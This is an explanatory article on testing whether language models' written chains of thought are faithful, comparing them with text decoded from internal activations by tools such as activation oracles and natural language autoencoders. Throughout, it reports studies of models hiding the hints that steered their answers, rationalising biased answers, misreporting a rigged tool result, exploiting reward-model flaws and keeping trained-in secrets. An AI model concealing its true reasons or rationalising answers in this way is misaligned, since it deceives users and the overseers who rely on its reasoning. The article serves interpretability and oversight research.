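# Comparing decoded activations with a language model's written reasoning

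## Written reasoning, hidden states and why they can differ

Comparing decoded activations with written reasoning is an experimental way to check whether a language model's account of its own reasoning is true. A language model is a program that continues text, and many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought often improves the answer, and developers can read it to look for errors or bad intentions. But the answer comes from numerical computation, most of which never becomes text, so the chain of thought can omit or misstate what determined the answer.

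### How a model produces its reasoning

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand entries or more. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, usually several thousand long, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. Within each layer, a component called attention brings information from earlier token positions into the current one, and another component then transforms the combined information.

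A layer does not overwrite the list it receives. It adds to it:

$$h_{\ell+1,\,t} = h_{\ell,\,t} + f_\ell(h_{\ell,1}, \dots, h_{\ell,t})$$

$h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers at token position $t** as it enters layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ is everything that layer computes. The running total is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position, so each value $h_{\ell,t}$ of the residual stream is an activation.

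After the last layer, the model converts the final list of numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again for the next token. The model generates the chain of thought and then the answer this way.

Each token the model writes becomes input to later computation. One pass through the layers allows only a fixed number of successive operations, so a long calculation has to store intermediate results somewhere. If the model writes "13", later positions can use it. The chain of thought is therefore partly working memory, which is the best reason to expect that reading it will reveal something about the computation.

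Through attention, later positions can draw on the internal results from earlier ones as well as on the text. These results hold far more information than the tokens do. Picking one token out of a hundred thousand conveys at most about 17 bits, while the activation behind that choice consists of thousands of numbers. Some research architectures reason in continuous internal states without using words at all, though Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that no developer has confirmed using one in a frontier model.

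A model's written explanation can leave out part of how it computed an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the computation worked like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and ran alongside other components that did actual addition. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying digits and did not mention the lookup.

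### Faithful, correct and plausible reasoning

Written reasoning is faithful when it correctly describes what led the model to its answer, though it need not list every internal operation. Barez and colleagues require it to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate. A step fails that standard if replacing it with its opposite would leave the answer unchanged, and a derivation fails if it omits the factor the conclusion depended on. They also require logical soundness, while conceding that a model's written reasoning can accurately describe bad reasoning. Soundness fits better under correctness, which is separate from faithfulness.

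A slightly extended version of one of their examples shows how the three notions differ. A model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The hypotenuse is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm.

- Faithful but incorrect: the model wrongly adds the legs to get a third side of 17, writes that down, and answers 34. The working is bad, and it is what produced the answer.
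- Correct but unfaithful: the prompt happens to contain the answer 30, the model takes it from there, and then writes out a flawless derivation with Pythagoras' theorem.
- Merely plausible: the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model goes through the theorem, copies the false total as its last step and never mentions where it came from. A hurried reader would accept it, yet the reasoning is neither correct nor faithful.

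Reasoning that a model writes before its answer may not be what produced the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested for this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting chains of thought short after each sentence and making the model answer at once. If the answer stopped changing early in the chain, the remaining sentences were probably post-hoc, meaning that the model wrote them after its conclusion was fixed. Post-hoc reasoning is not unfaithful by definition, since it can still describe the true grounds for the answer, but it can be unfaithful in more ways than reasoning that helped produce the answer.

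### The hint experiment

Researchers usually demonstrate unfaithful reasoning by planting a cue in the prompt. The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 arranged multiple-choice prompts for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. The models often followed the pattern on questions where it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on a suite of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and supported whichever option the model had picked.

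In 2025, Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to exam-style questions and measured how often a model's chain of thought acknowledged a hint that had influenced its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent.

Both models date from early 2025. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, has since run the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Young asked each model 498 questions without a hint, then again with a hint that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option. One hint cited a Stanford professor who favoured that option, and another imitated a tag from a leaked answer key. A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to the hinted answer. In those cases, another language model judged whether the chain of thought openly relied on the hint.

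Models disclosed the hint in 69.7 percent of the 10,276 answers it influenced. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of active parameters explained very little of this variation. Disclosure also varied considerably with the kind of hint. Models disclosed 79.4 percent of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5 percent of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation.

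DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the served model may have changed, and that the judge took a broader view of what counts as acknowledgement. The judging standard plausibly matters, because Young also scored the same answers with a second procedure and got higher rates. This procedure accepted certain key phrases immediately and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of judges. The overall rate rose to 82.6 percent, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9 to 97.3 percent. Mentions of the professor are evidently much more common than acknowledgements of relying on him, so a disclosure rate is hard to interpret without knowing which hints and judge produced it. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that tests of this kind can overstate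 unfaithfulness.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) describes a stricter test that builds on that distinction between mentioning a cue and acting on it. The researchers gave 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, cues about a user's leanings, such as political views. A model's reasoning passed only if it stated the decision to tailor the answer to those leanings. The cue was in the user's message in some prompts and came through a tool in others. A tool is a program the model can call, for example to fetch e-mails. The cue either summarized the preference plainly or consisted of raw material from which the model had to infer it.

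All 15 models disclosed their tailoring less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the cue. The gap between user message and tool was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling a model that its reasoning would be monitored did not reliably close this gap. A second judge from another developer gave higher disclosure rates but reproduced the main pattern. AI agents get much of their information through tools, so experiments that put every hint in the user's message probably overstate how open their reasoning is.

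There is less evidence on the leading closed models. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, though Anthropic reports scores for unfaithful thinking. Its more powerful models still show unfaithful thinking, but their scores are improving. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test similar to the hint experiment, in which testers introduce a controlled change and a second model judges from the chain of thought whether the change influenced Astra's answer. This worked less well on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought and more often wrote almost nothing. In two test environments, it worked less well even when the chains were long. There, the change shifted Astra's answers across many runs, but Astra wrote a rationale that looked independent of the change.

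In one of those two environments, which involves a patient's opinion, Astra's final answers cited the change more often than Sol's did. Young's open-weight models mostly showed the opposite pattern, with more acknowledgements in the chain of thought than in the final answer. A rough keyword count found them in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought and 28.6 percent of the final answers. A fair test therefore has to specify in advance whether it applies to the chain of thought or the final answer.

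### Unfaithful reasoning without planted cues

Planted hints are artificial and might create the problem they are meant to measure, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) did not use them in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of plain questions in the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", repeating each question ten times. The correct answer is Yes for exactly one question in each pair.

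Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered No, because India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly answered No in 126 of 200 attempts. In the example that Arcuschin and colleagues print, its written reasoning was that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

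Random error could produce some such pairs, so a pair counted only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards Yes or No across the whole group of similar questions, and the errors fell on the side of that lean. By these criteria, GPT-4o-mini failed on 13.49 percent of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04 percent (two pairs). These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their rates should not be applied to current models.

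A different wording may lead the model to recall different facts, which would be an innocent explanation for part of this. But in a median of 18 percent of the unfaithful pairs, the model used the same facts and changed only its argument, which faulty recall cannot explain.

The same researchers found a related failure in competition mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked for which $n$ the equation $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has solutions in positive integers. It tried a single set of numbers for $n = 2$, which failed, then claimed a "careful examination" and concluded that only $n = 1$ works. The conclusion is right, but nothing in the text supports it. In a new conversation, the same model judged the step invalid.

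Most chains of thought in these experiments did not have this fault, and written explanations do carry information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne and colleagues had other models predict how a model would behave, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and those of the best models corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. The result also held for chains of thought. Auditors therefore benefit from reading chains of thought, but they still need to know when a particular one is misleading.

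### Why the text cannot settle a single case

Each of Gemini's two arguments about the river looks acceptable on its own, and the fault appears only when they are compared. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore define unfaithfulness for the pair of questions rather than for a single answer. The hint experiment also depends on a comparison, because it needs the run without the hint. The other common tests that Davies and Bearman describe also work by intervention. Researchers alter steps to see whether the answer depends on them, or paraphrase the text to see whether its exact wording concealed something. No single test catches every failure, since each detects a different kind.

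Someone who monitors a deployed model usually has one transcript and no list of the cues that might have mattered. Running the model again is of limited help. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations for identical input, so a changed answer may be due to chance. Even many reruns measure only the model's tendency, not what decided the answer in that transcript. Some benchmarks, such as *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), do address single cases, but different processes can produce the same chain of thought. For example, a model that worked out the perimeter and a model that copied it can write the same derivation.

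The activations in those two histories would differ. Arcuschin and colleagues found early evidence of this kind by training small classifiers on activations, which showed that the model's lean towards Yes or No was partly present before it had written any reasoning. An activation translator turns an activation into words instead of testing for one chosen property, as a classifier does. A person or another model can then compare those words with the chain of thought from the same run and look for content that appears in only one of them.

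## What a mismatch would have to show

A mismatch between decoded text and a chain of thought does not by itself show that the written reasoning is unfaithful. An auditor also has to know whether the activation contained the decoded content, whether that content was relevant to the step in question, whether it affected the answer, and whether the model should have written it down.

### Kinds of mismatch

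A mismatch can be an omission, where the chain of thought never states the decoded content, or a contradiction, where the decoded content conflicts with what the model wrote at that point. Barez and colleagues describe a model that gives the length of a hypotenuse as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. If text decoded from the line with 16 already gave 13, it would contradict that written step.

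In early settlement, the answer can be decoded before the model has written the steps that supposedly produce it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found a case in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from that description. A user asked Opus to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. The decoded text suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate analysis of which internal features fed into the answer supported this.

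An early answer is compatible with real reasoning, because a model can guess first and then check. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) distinguishes kinds of reasoning by what the final answer depends on. In perfect stepwise reasoning, it depends only on the written intermediate step, while in perfect skip-step reasoning, it depends only on the original problem. A model that guesses early could be doing either, since a different intermediate result might still have overturned the guess.

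### Why silence shows little

Decoded text that mentions nothing suspicious does not rule out a problem with the model. An NLA decodes activations from one layer, at the token positions the auditor picks, and the descriptions in this study captured only about 60 to 80 percent of the variation among activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran into this when they looked for signs that Opus suspected it was being tested. They decoded 50 random tokens from each response. In a scenario that gives Opus a chance to blackmail an engineer, they found suspicion less often in the decoded text than in what Opus wrote. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, so the sample often missed the few relevant sentences. But even when they decoded tokens right next to a written suspicion, the decoded text didn't mention it.

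The choice of layer matters too. The same researchers examined a model trained to exploit known flaws in the system scoring its answers. An NLA placed just before the middle layer produced text about those flaws as a general idea, while one placed two-thirds of the way through produced text about particular biases but not the idea connecting them.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measures how often decoded text names a secret word, such as "moon", in models trained to hint at the word but never write it. The decoded text named the word at 14 to 27 percent of positions, so an auditor reading one random position would miss it at least 73 percent of the time. The translators came from the models as they were before the secret-word training, which may have reduced accuracy somewhat, but auditors will often face the same limitation.

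The absence of a written step from the decoded text is equally poor evidence that the model didn't use that step, since the decoder may have missed it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, worry that a regulator who believes NLAs reveal a model's true thoughts will treat the absence of an explanation as exoneration.

### From mismatch to unfaithfulness

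In an invented example, a user asks how many piano tuners work in a city of a million people and offers three options: (A) 20, (B) 100 and (C) 500. The user adds, "I think the answer is B." The model writes that the city has 400,000 households, that one in eight owns a piano, that each piano needs tuning twice a year and that a tuner can manage 1,000 tunings a year. That makes 100 tuners, so it answers B. The text decoded from the activations at the words "one in eight" reads "the user has suggested B", but the model never mentions the suggestion in its chain of thought.

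The estimates can vary enough to change the answer. With one piano for every twenty households and one tuning a year, the same calculation gives 20, which is option A. The cue is also realistic. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) lists "I think the answer is A" among the hints that earlier studies used.

The conclusion that this reasoning is unfaithful rests on four premises:

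1. The decoded text reports something the activation encodes.
2. That content belongs to the reasoning step with which the auditor compares it.
3. The content influenced the answer.
4. A faithful account would have stated it.

Premise 1 fails if the translator supplied the suggestion itself. The user's sentence appears only a few lines earlier, and a translator trained to predict nearby text could recover and paraphrase it, a fault known as text inversion. A description can be wrong even if the activation can be rebuilt from it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test by Chalnev in which the right activation was identified from its description, among 1,000 candidates, 95.7 percent of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the two halves of the system worked together, not that the descriptions were good.

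Šekrst and Geld explain that a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does. In the example, "The user has suggested B" might be enough to identify the activation. If the translator added "and the model is bending its estimate to match", the addition could be false without being penalized, as long as the wording still led to roughly the same activation. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* acknowledges that researchers cannot directly check whether an explanation is accurate, because they do not know what the activation encodes. The innocent explanation for the mismatch is that the activation held household figures and the translator filled in the rest.

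Even if the activation encodes the suggestion, that content could have nothing to do with piano ownership, and premise 2 would then be false. The suggestion remains available at every later position, so the activation may encode it because the model is already preparing a polite closing sentence such as "You're right, it's B." Barez and colleagues also note that most methods analyse activations one token at a time, while a reasoning step usually spans many words, so someone has to decide which tokens count as the step.

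Premise 3 is doubtful because models encode much that they do not use. The model might have settled on one in eight regardless of what the user thought. Finding the same concept in two places also does not show that it influenced the answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* that the overlap between the concepts active in a direct answer and those active in an answer after reasoning barely predicted how much the shared concepts affected the answer.

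An auditor could delete the suggestion and run the model again, but an unchanged answer would be ambiguous. Barez and colleagues describe redundant routes through a model, where one takes over if another is blocked. If the suggestion and the calculation were each enough to produce B, the model would still answer B if either one were removed, even if the suggestion had produced the answer in the original run.

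### What a faithful account may leave out

Even if the suggestion influenced the answer, premise 4 can fail, because a faithful account may not have needed to mention it. Faithfulness sometimes requires leaving information out. For example, an NLA can pick up a user's gender or occupation from the context. If these played no part in estimating the number of piano tuners, a chain of thought that listed them among its reasons would be misleading.

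Written reasoning also can't reasonably be expected to state everything the model used. A model may reach a result by several routes at once, while written reasoning presents one step after another and has to leave some out. Barez and colleagues therefore require only that it include the critical causal factors. Models sometimes omit even important ones. Wang and colleagues found concepts that affected the answer but were missing from the chain of thought.

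Zaman and Srivastava make the fullest case for leniency. They gave small Llama and Gemma models hints that changed their answers, and at least 80 percent of the resulting chains of thought failed the usual test because they did not mention the hint. In one of their other tests, they replaced the whole of each failed chain with an ellipsis. In many settings, more than 20 percent of the answers changed, so the text had influenced some of the answers.

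Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* chains would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance approached 90 percent for Gemma 3 4B with 16 chains but stayed below 50 percent for the two Llama models. When the hint was placed in metadata or marked with black squares, extra chains hardly raised the chance. They conclude that many chains leave out the professor's opinion because the written reasoning is compressed, since the model can evidently state the influence.

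That is some reason not to suspect concealment, but the transcript still omits the hint. The model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint was also inaccurate, with a precision of 36 percent and a recall of 31 percent. The ellipsis result held when the researchers kept only chains with no hint words, but the repeated-sampling estimates still depend on that model's judgments.

Their most relevant experiment asks how a hint reaches the answer. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with the hint, and let $c$ and $c_h$ be the chains of thought that the model writes for each. $p$ is the probability the model gives to the hinted answer:

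$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\right]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\right]$$

The direct effect comes from adding the hint while keeping the old chain. The indirect effect comes from leaving the hint out and substituting the chain that the hint produced. These chains did not mention the professor, but the indirect effect was still distinguishable from zero for every small model and dataset, so some of the professor's influence passed through the chains.

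In the piano example, the suggestion would have affected the answer indirectly if it led the model to write "one in eight" instead of "one in twenty", and the calculation then produced B. Every written step would have contributed to the answer, but the reader would still not know why the model chose that estimate.

The same study contains the kind of mismatch this check looks for. Using a simple translator that converts activations into vocabulary words, Zaman and Srivastava found words such as "Stanford" and "professor" at positions in chains that never contained them, often where a new reasoning step began. They searched for such positions, so the finding does not show how common these positions are. They interpret the omission as incompleteness, while a standard hint test would count the same chain as unfaithful, and more accurate decoding would not settle that disagreement.

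### Representing an intention and having one

Claims about intentions need more evidence than claims about facts. If the decoded text at "one in eight" read "agreeing with the user to please them", the model might have that aim. It might also be predicting how an obliging assistant would continue, or representing what the user hopes to hear. A model that writes dialogue for a burglar has to encode the burglar's plan, but we wouldn't expect its written reasoning to report that plan as its own.

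This confusion has already led to false alarms. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked 50 ordinary coding transcripts for signs that Opus thought it was being tested, they flagged two, but both were conversations about designing evaluations. The decoded text correctly reflected the subject of those conversations, but it wasn't evidence of what Opus believed about its own situation.

In the rigged-tool case, the decoded text referred to deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its misreported answer. The researchers concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. That reading is sensible, but it relies partly on the absence of references to deception at earlier tokens.

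Intervening on the activation helps only to a limited extent. The same researchers asked Opus for a random odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus almost always gave an even number. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the decoded text, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation, after which Opus gave odd numbers much more often. The researchers take this as evidence that the NLA had captured a belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the intervention would have the same effect if the NLA had instead captured a representation of the task instructions or a disposition towards a certain output.

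Their objection does not affect the causal result. An auditor with similar evidence about the piano tuners could say that the answer depended on the user's suggestion, which would be enough to question the reasoning. The auditor would need further evidence to say that the model wanted to flatter the user.

### Rival definitions and the omissions that matter

Researchers can agree on everything that happened inside the model and still disagree about whether its reasoning was faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) distinguishes methods that test whether the whole chain of reasoning reveals the influential parts of the prompt from methods that examine how the steps relate to each other.

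Barez and colleagues require both disclosure and reasoning steps that matter to the answer. *CASE* (2026) uses a purely causal definition, in which the prompt produces the reasoning, the reasoning produces the answer, and the prompt has no direct effect on the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) also treats such a direct effect as a failure, and notes that a chain of reasoning can be necessary for the answer and still omit prompt information that matters.

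Applied to the piano tuners, these requirements come apart:

| How the model reached B | Critical factors disclosed | Written steps matter | No route around the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| It calculated, and the suggestion had no influence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The suggestion shifted the estimates, and the calculation gave B | No | Yes | Yes |
| The suggestion shifted the estimates and also favoured B directly | No | Yes | No |
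| The suggestion fixed B, and the calculation was decoration | No | No | No |

Decoded text that mentions the suggestion is compatible with every row. If faithfulness requires disclosure, omitting the suggestion counts against the written reasoning once the auditor has shown that it influenced the answer. If faithfulness requires only that the steps matter, the omission is irrelevant, and the auditor should look for signs that the model settled on its answer early, such as B being decodable before the first estimate. If faithfulness rules out shortcuts, the auditor needs to know how the model reached its answer, which a translator does not reveal.

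The disputed case, in which a hint distorts a model's working, does occur. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value of 0.8 so that its derivation would end at 4.

*Position* (2026) offers a definition that is easier to test, in which the model's behaviour on altered inputs has to match what its reasoning implied. A translator would mainly help an auditor choose how to alter the input. After reading "the user has suggested B" in the translation, the auditor could change the suggestion to A and see whether the piano estimates fell.

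For someone monitoring a model, disclosure is the most useful standard, because reasoning can meet the other causal requirements and still hide what steered it. Young notes that earlier work found models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor when they omit key factors. A workable test is whether a reader who knew the missing factor would expect a different answer in a similar case. Knowing about Claude 3.5 Haiku's unreported lookup table for adding 36 and 59 would not change the expected answer, since the sum is 95 by either method. But a reader who knew that the user's opinion had set the estimates would expect 20 tuners if the user had suggested A.

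Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call an account that leaves out an internal shortcut lossy but not false, and one that rationalises a biased answer actively misleading. Zaman and Srivastava object that requiring the model to mention the hint imposes a particular ranking of the factors behind a decision. The objection is fair when there are too many legitimate considerations to include them all. It is much weaker in the piano tuner example, where the user's opinion would count as evidence only if the user knew something about the trade. A model relying on the opinion for that reason could have said so in one sentence.

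## How activations are translated into text

Most activation translators receive numbers from the residual stream but not the original conversation. An auditor runs the model on a transcript, saves the activation at a chosen layer and token position, and passes it to the translator. The translator then produces a ranked list of tokens, an answer to a question, or several paragraphs of description, depending on the method.

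### From single tokens to sentences

In 2020, a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which borrows the model's own procedure for choosing tokens. At the end of a normal run, the model rescales its final activation and multiplies it by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens does the same to an activation $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer:

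$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

Here, norm is the rescaling, $W_U$ is the scoring matrix (the unembedding matrix), and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a list of the tokens that would be most probable if the model skipped its remaining layers.

The logit lens works only if early and late layers represent information in the same way, and often they don't. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) notes that early activations stay close to the input token, while only the final ones feed directly into the vocabulary scores. A later variant, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer, but its output is still a list of tokens.

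Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, use the model itself to translate a saved activation into sentences. The researcher writes a prompt such as "Describe the following in one sentence:", followed by a placeholder token. While the model processes this prompt, the researcher replaces its activation at the placeholder with the saved one. The model then continues the prompt as if the placeholder had meant whatever the saved activation encodes. The two methods are similar, and *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) adapts both for a comparison, inserting the activation at one placeholder for Patchscopes and at five consecutive ones for SelfIE.

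Neither method needs training, which saves computation but makes both unreliable. In normal use, a model never receives a middle-layer activation as input. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave one to a copy of a model without extra training, in place of a token, the copy wrote nonsense. Fluent output can also be wrong. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) cites evidence that familiar word associations can override the information in the inserted activation.

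LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the receiving model. They generated conversations in which an assistant had hidden instructions to adopt some trait, such as talking like a pirate. They saved activations from these conversations and paired them with questions like "What is the assistant's tone?" Since they had written the instructions, they knew the answers, and they fine-tuned a copy of the model to give those answers from the activations. But this kind of training requires researchers to already know something about what the activations encode.

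### Activation oracles

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses the question-and-answer format of LatentQA with much broader training. An activation oracle is meant to answer any question about an activation, including questions unlike those in its training data.

To ask whether a film review is positive, for example, a researcher first runs the target model on the review and saves some activations from one layer, say three from layer 18. The oracle's prompt then states the layer number, followed by three placeholder tokens and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" As the oracle processes the prompt, software adds the saved activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders, near the start of its stack of layers:

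$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here, $h_i$ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder $i$, and $v_i$ is the saved one. The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the formula rescales $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$ before adding it. Only the direction of the saved activation reaches the oracle. This lets the oracle accept activations from different layers without separate calibration, but it discards any information their length carried. LatentQA overwrites the activation at the previous layer. Karvonen and colleagues chose addition because overwriting at this layer made activations grow about 100,000-fold during training.

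The oracle starts as a copy of the target model. For the open-weight models, training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The researchers trained it on about a million examples of three kinds:

- 64,000 questions about hidden instructions, from the LatentQA data.
- 336,000 yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing datasets, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense or a statement is true.
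- 600,000 context-prediction tasks, in which the oracle receives activations from a stretch of text and has to write the tokens that come just before or after it.

Context prediction needs no human labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they need from any collection of text. When Karvonen and colleagues held the total at 400,000 examples, a mixture that included context prediction beat one without it on most measures. The task also trains the oracle to reconstruct nearby text, an ability that text inversion depends on.

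They tested the oracles on four auditing tasks. In three of them, a model had learned to keep a secret:

- The Taboo task uses secret-word models like those described earlier. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, against 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method.
- Another model follows an instruction hidden in its prompt in an encoded form and refuses to reveal it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59 percent of the time, against 52 percent.
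- A third model answers as if it knew the user's gender but denies knowing it. The oracle again did better than the earlier interpretability methods.

On the fourth task, an auditing agent had to find out what kind of bad advice a model had been fine-tuned to give, such as risky financial advice. The oracle received the difference between the activations of the original and fine-tuned models. It did about as well as an existing method that needs tuning for each task. Both scored 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the topic of the fine-tuning but not that the advice was bad.

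These are good results for a method that was never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, but the accuracy on Taboo is still low. For each of the three secret-keeping tasks, the researchers wrote two questions and reported results for the better one, which they picked using separate validation prompts. The tasks concern secrets that fine-tuning put into a model or taught it to keep. A chain of thought that leaves out a user's suggestion is a different problem, because the suggestion is in the prompt and the auditor wants to know whether the model used it.

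In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) brought the training closer to that problem. They thought many LatentQA questions were about details of a prompt that an activation may not contain, which would teach the oracle to guess. To replace these questions, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 chains of thought from the target model. Claude split each one in two and wrote a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. An oracle can do well on such questions only by predicting how the reasoning will continue.

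Bauer and colleagues also trained context prediction on text the target model had written itself, used activations from five neighbouring layers and doubled the strength of the injected activations. Together with the new questions, these changes raised the oracle's score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new questions gave the largest single gain, taking the score to 0.310. Bauer and colleagues nevertheless call the gains in capability marginal. They think the main improvement is that the oracle is easier to use, because it follows instructions better and gives more specific answers.

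*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a newer recipe from Choi and colleagues to train an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B. The recipe inserts the activation from each layer of the target into the corresponding layer of the oracle. Predicting the next step of a chain of thought makes up only 5 percent of the training data, while questions about the user and context prediction on web text make up 37.5 percent each. The oracle can read activations from up to 2,048 tokens of a transcript at once.

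### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder relies on the idea that a good description of an activation should contain enough information to rebuild it. Its main training doesn't require the questions or the examples with known answers that an oracle needs.

Autoencoders compress data and then reconstruct it. In the sparse autoencoders common in interpretability research, the compressed form is a weighted combination of learned components, which researchers have to label afterwards. In an NLA, according to Šekrst and Geld, the compressed form is an English description.

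Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use three copies of the same language model. The target model stays frozen and supplies the activations, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through. The activation verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted in place of one token, and writes several short paragraphs. The activation reconstructor, which contains only the target's layers up to the one being read, receives the description but none of the original text.

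The reconstructor's activations differ from the original activation because they come from reading a description of it. A learned linear map therefore converts the reconstructor's activation at its last token into an estimate of the original activation.

If $h$ is the original activation, $z$ the description and $AR(z)$ the reconstruction, training tries to minimize the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

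The researchers scale all activations to length 1 before computing this. To make the error easier to interpret, they compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$. This gives the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\right]}$$

Suppose always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.50, and reconstruction from the descriptions gives 0.15. The FVE is then $1 - 0.15/0.50 = 0.70$. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and one no better than guessing the average would score 0.

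#### Training in two stages

Training begins with a warm start, which teaches both models what a description should look like. The researchers cut ordinary texts off at random points and saved the target's activation at the last token. They gave each shortened text to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked it to summarize the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. The warm start usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

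The summaries are guesses by another model, which read the text but had no access to the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that using them introduces unknown biases. The summaries' influence is still visible in the finished NLAs, which write in the same format of short paragraphs with headings.

In the second stage, the two models train together, with the verbalizer learning by reinforcement learning. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several candidate descriptions. The reconstructor estimates the activation from each one, and the candidates that lead to smaller errors get higher rewards. This makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the better ones. The reconstructor adjusts its weights directly to reduce its error on the same descriptions. The verbalizer can't be trained this way because its output consists of discrete words, and the error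 can't be passed back through them.

This raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. The FVE improves roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain requires multiplying the number of steps by about the same factor.

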